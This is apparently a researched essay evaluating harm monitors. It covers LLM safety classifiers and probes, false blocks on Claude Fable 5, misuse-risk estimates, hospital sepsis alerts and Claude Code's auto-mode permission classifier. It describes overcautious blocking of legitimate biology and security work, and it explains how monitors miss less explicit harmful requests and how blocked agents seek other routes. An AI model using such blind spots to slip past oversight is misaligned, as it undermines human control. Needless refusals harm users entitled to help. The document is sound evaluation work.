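In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, each in three versions that asked for the same thing at different levels of explicitness. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the 647 requests in the least explicit version and 12 in the most explicit.

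Karne then tested seven monitors: four text classifiers, two activation probes, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The threshold for each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot conversations. These are the results for the least explicit version:

| Monitor | AUC | Detected among 307 refused requests | Detected among 340 answered requests |
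|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. This gap was hard to see from the AUCs, most of which were above 0.85. The linear probe had a higher AUC than gpt-oss-safeguard but caught well under half as many of the answered requests. Results on the most explicit version of the requests were close to the invented example above. Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of them, but the model would have answered only six of the roughly 600 it caught.

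Karne argues that the model and the monitors miss the same requests because both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. In one test, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's internal activations towards those of explicit wording, without changing the text of the answered requests. The share of these requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A shift of the same kind, learned only from harmless requests, raised the share to 96%.

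The data give little support to the more innocent explanation that the milder requests the model answers are less harmful, so the monitors are right to flag them less often. With the four text classifiers pooled, the gap appeared in all eight categories of harm, and two automated graders both rated the model's answer harmful for 86% of the requests whose wording decided whether it refused. The size of the gap is less certain. With a second model, Qwen3-32B, the text classifiers' ratios on the least explicit version ranged from 1.0, meaning no gap, to 3.4. Both models are open, and the requests were single English messages from benchmarks, so the figures may not carry over to the largest commercial chatbots or to real attackers.

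### Stacking and retraining

In Karne's test, combining monitors rarely beat using the best one alone at the same false alarm rate. The test used 344 requests that the model refused in the most explicit version but answered in a less explicit one. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. Adding WildGuard and blocking whenever either monitor flagged a request cut the misses to 108, but raised the false alarm rate to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116. When the combined false alarm rate was limited to 1%, no pair used this way beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs.

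Retraining worked much better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 requests and tested it on the rest. Detection among the answered requests rose from 24% to 98%. But the classifier also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from 0.6%, apparently because its training data included such wording only in harmful examples. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three versions, that false alarm rate fell to 1.1% and detection was still 89%.

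The improvement still came with more false alarms for another group of users. The retrained classifier flagged 9.4% of harmless prompts that contain a violent-sounding word, such as a question about killing a Python process (stopping a program), compared with 0.4% for the original. Another round of changes lowered this to 4.8%, with detection at 88%. None of these problems showed up in the overall false alarm rate, because Karne set every version to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

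### Comparing monitors with refusals

A model's refusals can also serve as a detector, with their own detection and false alarm rates. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 monitors that read activations with this baseline. On a set of 2,248 reworded prompts, the median refusal rates across 15 open models were 32% for harmful prompts and 4.5% for harmless ones. The study set every monitor to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused.

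At that setting, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful prompts when it used the activations at the end of the user's request. Simple probes at the same point caught 31% to 36%, about as many as text-only classifiers. Latent Guard caught 44% when it used the activations just before the reply, but those activations largely reflect the model's decision about whether to refuse. On the full set of prompts, only monitors that closely tracked this decision clearly did better than the refusals. These monitors work partly by detecting when the model nearly refused, and they miss the same kinds of harmful prompts that the model does.

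Mishra and colleagues split the gain over refusals into two parts:

gain = share answered × detection rate among answered − share refused × miss rate among refused

For Latent Guard just before the reply, the median values give 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or 12 percentage points gained and 2 lost. Subtracting the loss makes sense if the monitor replaces the model's refusals. In a deployed chatbot the model still refuses, so the 2 points aren't lost. The monitor adds 12 points of detection and falsely flags up to another 4.5% of harmless prompts.

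Even 12 points is probably an overestimate. The study counted a reply as an answer unless it contained a phrase from a fixed list of refusals. In an audit of 135 such "answers" to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in different words. Among twelve replies to prompts that the monitor had flagged, three or four complied outright. If that share held generally, the monitor's real contribution would be about 4 points, though twelve replies are far too few to rely on. Karne's labels are more trustworthy because a language model judged each reply and human annotators checked a sample.

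### Classifiers in production

Unlike the monitors in these two studies, Anthropic's classifiers also read the model's answers. A refusal contains no dangerous information, so a classifier that reads answers should flag fewer requests that the model refuses anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version, named after the "constitution", the written rules about allowed and forbidden content that guide its training data. That version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

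*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a small language model trained as a classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores. The system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that reads everything. Anthropic ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

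The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% makes the new design look better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and an intermediate design refused 0.036%. A refusal rate also counts both correct and mistaken blocks, and if dangerous conversations are very rare, nearly all the blocks are mistakes.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. In about 198,000 attempts over some 1,700 hours, they found one serious weakness, meaning a technique that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. No technique worked on all eight. Attackers found 13 such weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. But with counts this small, chance could explain the difference. If the two systems were equally weak, attackers would find one or none in the new one about 15% of the time.

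Combining the probe with the text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, which seems to conflict with Karne's results on stacking. The results may differ because Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of two classifiers that were trained on the same specialised data and could read the answers, while most of Karne's combinations blocked whenever either monitor raised a flag. Cunningham and colleagues used the test data to choose the weights for the average, but equal weights did nearly as well.

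Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble ordinary security work. In setting the threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a missed attack as two and a half times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security request that looks like an attack. These weights make false alarms more likely for security professionals than for other users. In tests, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless security requests and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about security. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of attacks spread over several messages.

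Most of those tests included attacks whether or not Gemini would have answered them. The exception was the set of attacks rewritten as stories, where an automated check confirmed that each prompt drew a harmful answer. The probe missed 42% of these, its highest miss rate on any of the five attack sets. This fits Karne's finding, although the rewriting may also have made the attacks harder to detect.

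### False blocks

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the clearest recent case of false blocks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. When the classifier raises a flag, a less capable model answers instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

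The blocks heavily affected certain professions. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a switch to the weaker model at the start of nearly every session, including one in which the only input was "hello!". SC Media collected complaints from security researchers. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said the model rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post, and Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. Anthropic had conceded at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

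In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks to the weaker model in its tests. The drop was largest for ordinary health and classroom questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. In July, Anthropic had similarly said it expected to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until it could better identify legitimate users. It also blocked a large fraction of lower-risk security requests as a safety margin.

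OpenAI gives some security researchers broader access through an invitation-only programme, and Anthropic has a programme for life scientists that relaxes the safeguards on some of its other models. Verifying users seems better than loosening the threshold in these fields, since the same request can be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. It also creates a new risk, because a malicious insider or someone with a stolen account could use the broader access.

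Users can report false blocks only if they see them. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology for launching Fable 5 with some safeguards that users couldn't see. The company had chosen them because it could target them more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false alarms. It replaced them with a visible switch to the weaker model.

The harm from false blocks depends greatly on how broad the classifier is. If each false block wastes ten minutes, a service that blocks 0.05% of a million daily conversations would waste at most 30,000 hours a year, or about 15 people's full-time work. Even a slight reduction in the risk of a biological attack would justify that loss. Blocking 5% would waste a hundred times as much time, and it could also slow work that prevents harm, such as developing vaccines and repairing software. The broader block is worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse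 to outweigh these losses.

### Estimating the misuse prevented

The number of blocks does not show how many attacks were prevented. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN that the company had found about 35 potentially concerning biology research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic could not be certain whether the people behind them intended harm. It described the people in its five case studies as working scientists, though they had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

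Even when a blocked user clearly intended harm, the block may not have prevented any, because the user might have given up, failed in the laboratory or found the same help elsewhere. A company can't measure the difference with a randomized trial, since it would have to let half of the weapons requests through, and successful attacks are too rare to compare anyway. The value of a block also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around its cyber safeguards gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. Help with finding the flaw would have been serious then, but it rates zero now that every scanner detects it.

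Developers therefore have to estimate how much misuse they prevent. One way is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a calculation of the risk that deploying a model adds. The developer first estimates the risk without deployment, based on how long it takes to cause the harm and how many people would put in that time. The developer then estimates the risk with the model deployed, using tests of how long people need to get past the safeguards, and subtracts the first estimate from the second.

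The figures below are invented. They assume that halving the work doubles the number of attempts, and that 5% of attempts succeed.

| Situation | Hours of work per attempt | Attempts per year | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI without safeguards | 500 | 40 | 2.0 |
| AI with safeguards that take 500 hours to defeat | 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 |

Here the safeguards prevent one attack a year, but deployment still adds half an attack a year compared with no AI. A developer can honestly report either number, but readers will get a very different impression from each.

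The time needed to defeat the safeguards, 500 hours in the example, is hard to estimate even after extensive testing. The tester who found the one serious weakness in Anthropic's newer system spent 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,700. If attackers needed only 30 extra hours, the safeguards in the example would prevent about 0.1 attacks a year. If they needed 1,700, using the AI would take longer than working without it, and the safeguards would prevent 1.5 attacks a year.

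Attackers also gain more than time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the paper's nine scenarios, and all four factors contributed. The example holds the chance of success fixed and ignores damage, so it may understate both the danger of the unprotected model and the value of the safeguards.

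The weakest assumption is that someone who can't get past one company's safeguards has no easier option than to keep trying. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the strength of safeguards varies greatly between companies, so an attacker stopped by one model may find another that helps. Suppose a rival model offers the same help and its safeguards take 100 hours to defeat. Each attempt then takes 600 hours, so attackers make about 33 attempts a year and succeed in 1.7 of them. The first company's safeguards now prevent about 0.3 attacks a year instead of 1, although they block the same requests. If the rival has no safeguards, the first company's safeguards prevent no attacks.

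The company's safety case would look better here because the rival is already on the market. The risk before deployment is therefore 1.7 attacks a year, and releasing the company's better-protected model does not increase it.

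## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Unlike chatbot companies, hospitals can compare deaths on wards with and without an alert. Several have done so for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) reports about 21.4 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2021. Antibiotics and intravenous fluids work better the earlier they start. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to 4% higher mortality.

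Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, sells a monitor called the Epic Sepsis Model. It calculates a new score between 0 and 100 from each patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes. When the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, the software alerts a nurse or doctor.

### The first version

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled external validations from 11 sites and found a lower AUC of 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72.

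The best-known test covered 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At a standard threshold score of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases with a precision of 12%. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases even though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays, according to the US research institute NHLBI.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient fell ill.

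### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022, built from decision trees that each hospital can retrain on its own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays, including emergency visits, at four US health systems. All four had retrained it on local data. For each system, the researchers chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

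| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarm rate per stay | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

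Version 2 outperformed the first version at every site. Only Michigan's AUC fell below the range Epic reports (0.83 to 0.86), and only by 0.01. Precision also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a flag there was less likely to be correct than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about 50% of MetroHealth's flags would have been correct.

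The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy one from elsewhere. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Version 2 doesn't give reliable scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Even a better model would miss these cases unless the hospital also drew blood sooner.

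### Accuracy per stay and per prediction

A patient in hospital for several days gets hundreds of scores, and researchers have to decide how to turn them into one result. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this, using the same model and 31,951 stays for both. The data came from three hospitals near Boston, where version 2 ran silently, so no staff saw its alerts.

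The first method gives each hospital stay one score, which is the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. With this method, the AUC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

In the second method, Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the model hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. They took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. On average, the AUC was 0.62 and precision was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

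The first method makes the model look better than it is because it uses information that staff don't have. For septic patients, it includes only the hours just before they developed sepsis, so it ignores any false alerts earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also went home after a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alerts.

Hospital buyers usually see the AUC per stay, which Epic and most outside researchers report, but nurses see individual alerts and have to decide whether each patient is getting worse now. A nurse may see close to 24 false alerts for every true one, depending on how often the software repeats alerts for the same patient. If it alerted only once per stay, the ratio would be nearer six to one, but the three hospitals would still have had about 58 flagged stays a day, 50 of them without sepsis.

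The AUC of 0.62 may be unusually low. The Boston hospitals hadn't retrained the model on their own patients, and Wong and colleagues found AUCs per prediction of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. But precision was just as poor in their study, at 3% to 5%. The two studies differ on how well the model ranks patients from hour to hour, but in both, nearly all of its alerts are false when staff see every one.

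Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours after each alert cut the number of alerts substantially but left precision low. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, the same rule reduced the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. According to them, this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, which mutes the alert that would have come at the right time.

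### Alerts that arrive after treatment has begun

A correct alert helps only if staff haven't already acted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how often they had, as part of testing the first version of Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They looked for the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is). In 85% of sepsis cases, such a sign came before the patient met the formal criteria.

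| Scores included | AUC | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment or testing | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model flagged 79% of sepsis cases at some point, but only 20% before clinicians started to act. Roughly three quarters of its correct flags therefore came too late to give staff new information. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed treatment. Early scores also use fewer test results, which could explain some of the fall in AUC.

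*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in two Houston emergency departments. In half of the 2,253 visits with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. The median warning time was zero minutes.

Version 2 does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the clinicians' first order, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. The median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. In Oregon the median was 3.4 hours, but the lead was close to zero in a quarter of the correctly flagged cases.

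Those alerts were live, which could have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. The Boston alerts were silent, so they couldn't have had this effect. The AUC per stay there was still 0.86, so the distortion is probably small.

Patients may need treatment before they meet the formal criteria for sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the criteria that many models learn to predict. In Boston, the median alert came only two hours before patients met the criteria. Clinicians reading a written case may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy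 ward, but a model can evidently predict the criteria in advance and still alert staff after the patient needed treatment.

### The SCREEN trial

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the main randomised evidence, which comes from the SCREEN trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert used a simple rule instead of machine learning, and went off when a patient showed two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

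The software applied the rule on every ward from the start, but at first it hid the alerts. The researchers randomised the order in which groups of wards were shown them, usually adding a group every two months until every ward had visible alerts. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits a hospital that eventually wants the system on every ward, but the patients treated with visible alerts come later, on average, than those treated without them.

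Of the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the 30,613 other patients. After adjusting for the time period and for differences between wards, the researchers found a 15% lower risk of death with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

The adjusted figure is fairer because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so the result depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic's effect on each ward. Critical Care Reviews, which appraises trials, rates the trial's internal validity as moderate.

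The effect also looks large for the amount of extra treatment. The trial's estimate of one death prevented per 206 patients screened implies about 143 deaths prevented. Among the 4,299 patients who set off a visible alert, 14.4% received fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those whose alerts were hidden. New antibiotics were given at any time on the ward to 80.8% and 72.2%, respectively. About 330 more patients therefore received prompt fluids and 370 more received antibiotics, or one death prevented for every two or three extra patients treated. Some patients may have received the same treatment sooner rather than extra treatment, and the treatment figures are unadjusted, but a true effect smaller than 15% seems more likely.

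The alerts may also have done harm. After adjustment, the odds of an emergency call for a patient in collapse were 24% higher on wards with alerts, the odds of starting dialysis were 20% higher, and the odds of *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure.

### Smaller trials and observational studies

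*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes two smaller randomised trials. In a US emergency department, 598 patients with sepsis received either standard care or care with an early warning flag from Epic's model that also notified a pharmacist. The flag cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients in that group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert with an AUC of 0.93 cut the median time to antibiotics from 50 to 46 minutes.

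The Epic flag saved 42 minutes and the Thai alert saved four, although independent tests of Epic's first version had found AUCs far below 0.93. The Thai hospital was already fast, so no alert could have helped much. Sending the Epic flag to a pharmacist probably mattered too, because pharmacists have access to the drugs. When Kamran and colleagues published their results, an Epic spokesperson similarly told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals with other workflows had reported benefits from the same model (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*).

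Few other studies of machine-learning alerts have measured outcomes; *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only 3 of 11 had done so. One of the three, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), evaluated COMPOSER, a system at two emergency departments in San Diego. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before its introduction with 1,152 from the five months after. Mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. They estimated with a statistical model that it would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER, so they credit the system with a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 lives saved.

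More than half of that benefit comes from the predicted rise, which nobody can check. The drop was significant at only one of the two hospitals. It is also hard to explain by faster treatment. If each hour of delay raises mortality by 4%, a 17% relative reduction would require treating every septic patient about four hours sooner, but the share who got antibiotics on time was only 1.8 percentage points higher than predicted. COMPOSER may well have saved some lives, but probably fewer than 22.

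TREWS, another machine-learning system, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed promptly had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays than the rest.

This comparison shows that prompt confirmation is associated with higher survival, but differences between the patients may explain the association. Suppose 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, while another 1,000 have vague symptoms and a 20% risk. Suppose also that clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the vague ones, and that speed has no effect on survival. Mortality would still be 13.3% after a quick confirmation and 17.5% after a slow one or none. The bias can also make prompt confirmation look worse than it is, if staff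 respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. Researchers can adjust for age or blood pressure, but not for signs that a nurse noticed and didn't record.

No one has yet reported whether version 2 of Epic's model reduces deaths, but Emory's figures allow a rough estimate. In two months, the model correctly flagged about 1,130 patients at Emory, where 181 septic patients (9.6%) died in hospital. If staff had treated every flagged patient 1.4 hours sooner, the median lead, and each hour really changes mortality by 4%, they would have prevented about 6 of those deaths. The model would also have flagged about 3,400 patients without sepsis. Some patients had much longer leads, which would raise the estimate, but no hospital acts at once on every alert, which would lower it. An AUC of 0.90 may therefore translate into a few percent fewer sepsis deaths.

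### How clinicians respond to frequent alerts

Staff answered most alerts in the studies that recorded their responses. COMPOSER produced 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses closed only 5.9% without giving a response. More than half the time, they chose the option to notify a doctor immediately. For TREWS, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of 31,591 alerts, 53% of them within an hour. On the SCREEN wards, where staff had been trained to respond to alerts, nurses and doctors each acknowledged just over 70% of them.

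Acknowledging an alert is much easier than acting on it. In SCREEN, only about one in seven patients with a visible alert had a lactate test within 12 hours, and about as many received fluids. Some of the others needed neither, since the rule also flags patients who aren't septic.

Staff can also respond to an alert promptly but wrongly. Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old man with sepsis would wait 7.7 hours from arrival for antibiotics if the nurse responded to the COMPOSER alert by choosing to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Nurses presumably recognised the clearer cases, which doctors would have treated sooner anyway, so the nurse's response explains only part of the difference.

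Less evidence exists about what happens when alerts are frequent and mostly false. Tuttle and colleagues expect that staff couldn't keep responding if there were 24 false alerts for each true one, but no clinician saw the alerts in their study. Ostermayer and colleagues point to alert fatigue from messages about patients whom doctors are already treating. Nurses using COMPOSER received few alerts and answered nearly all of them, which fits the idea that rarer alerts get more attention. But their hospitals also had a strong interest in sepsis and designed the alert around the nurses. A better test would randomly assign different alert thresholds to similar wards and compare the responses.

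Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a precision of 60% might be a reasonable balance between alert fatigue and better decisions. None of these systems comes close to that precision when it has to catch most cases. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. At one hospital, after feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before raising an alert, which reduced the warning time.

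## Permission prompts in coding agents: human approval against an automatic classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own computer, where one bad command can delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic at first relied on the user to prevent such mistakes. Under the default settings described in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent had to ask before every file write and shell command. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, which leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, and in August it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers.

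Whether a person or a classifier reviews an action, the agent can't take it until the review is done, so unlike many sepsis alerts, a correct flag can't arrive too late. Harmful actions can still get through when people approve nearly everything or when the classifier doesn't see the action.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For these users, the alternative to auto mode is often no review.

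Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of decisions in auto mode. Claude Code first applies the user's rules on what to allow, refuse or ask about, but suspends those broad enough to let the agent run any code. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks, except in a few protected locations. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

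Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier as a language model that works in two stages. The model first makes a quick decision to allow or block a call, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before making a final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. The second stage therefore removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses.

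The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This stops the agent from arguing its way past the check, and keeps hostile instructions on a web page from reaching the classifier. But the classifier also lacks some facts it needs. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a list of jobs and picks one, the classifier can't see the list and so can't check whose job it is.

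When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code notifies the user and returns the refusal to the agent, which usually looks for another way to do the task. The user can retry the blocked action with manual approval. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. In unattended runs nobody can answer a prompt, so the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

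### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

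The testers blocked 13.6% of them and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have stopped six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed. Karne found a similar pattern in chatbots, where monitors tend to miss the requests that the model itself fails to refuse.

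The testers probably did worse than programmers would at work, because they had no data of their own to lose. Someone responsible for a live customer database would presumably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors the classifier, whereas in real use the danger often depends on what the user meant. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used, or the false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. If there were only a dozen commands, one or two of them could change the 89% figure substantially.

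Even so, these problems seem unlikely to explain all of a 75-percentage-point gap. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He also wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may be because people who approve everything quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their everyday work.

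Users approve 97% of permission prompts in production. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands, and auto mode lets through more than 99% of ordinary calls.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do push back on some requests. Plans come up much less often than commands and describe the whole task, so they are easier to judge. But people often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

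### Rare targets and false alarms

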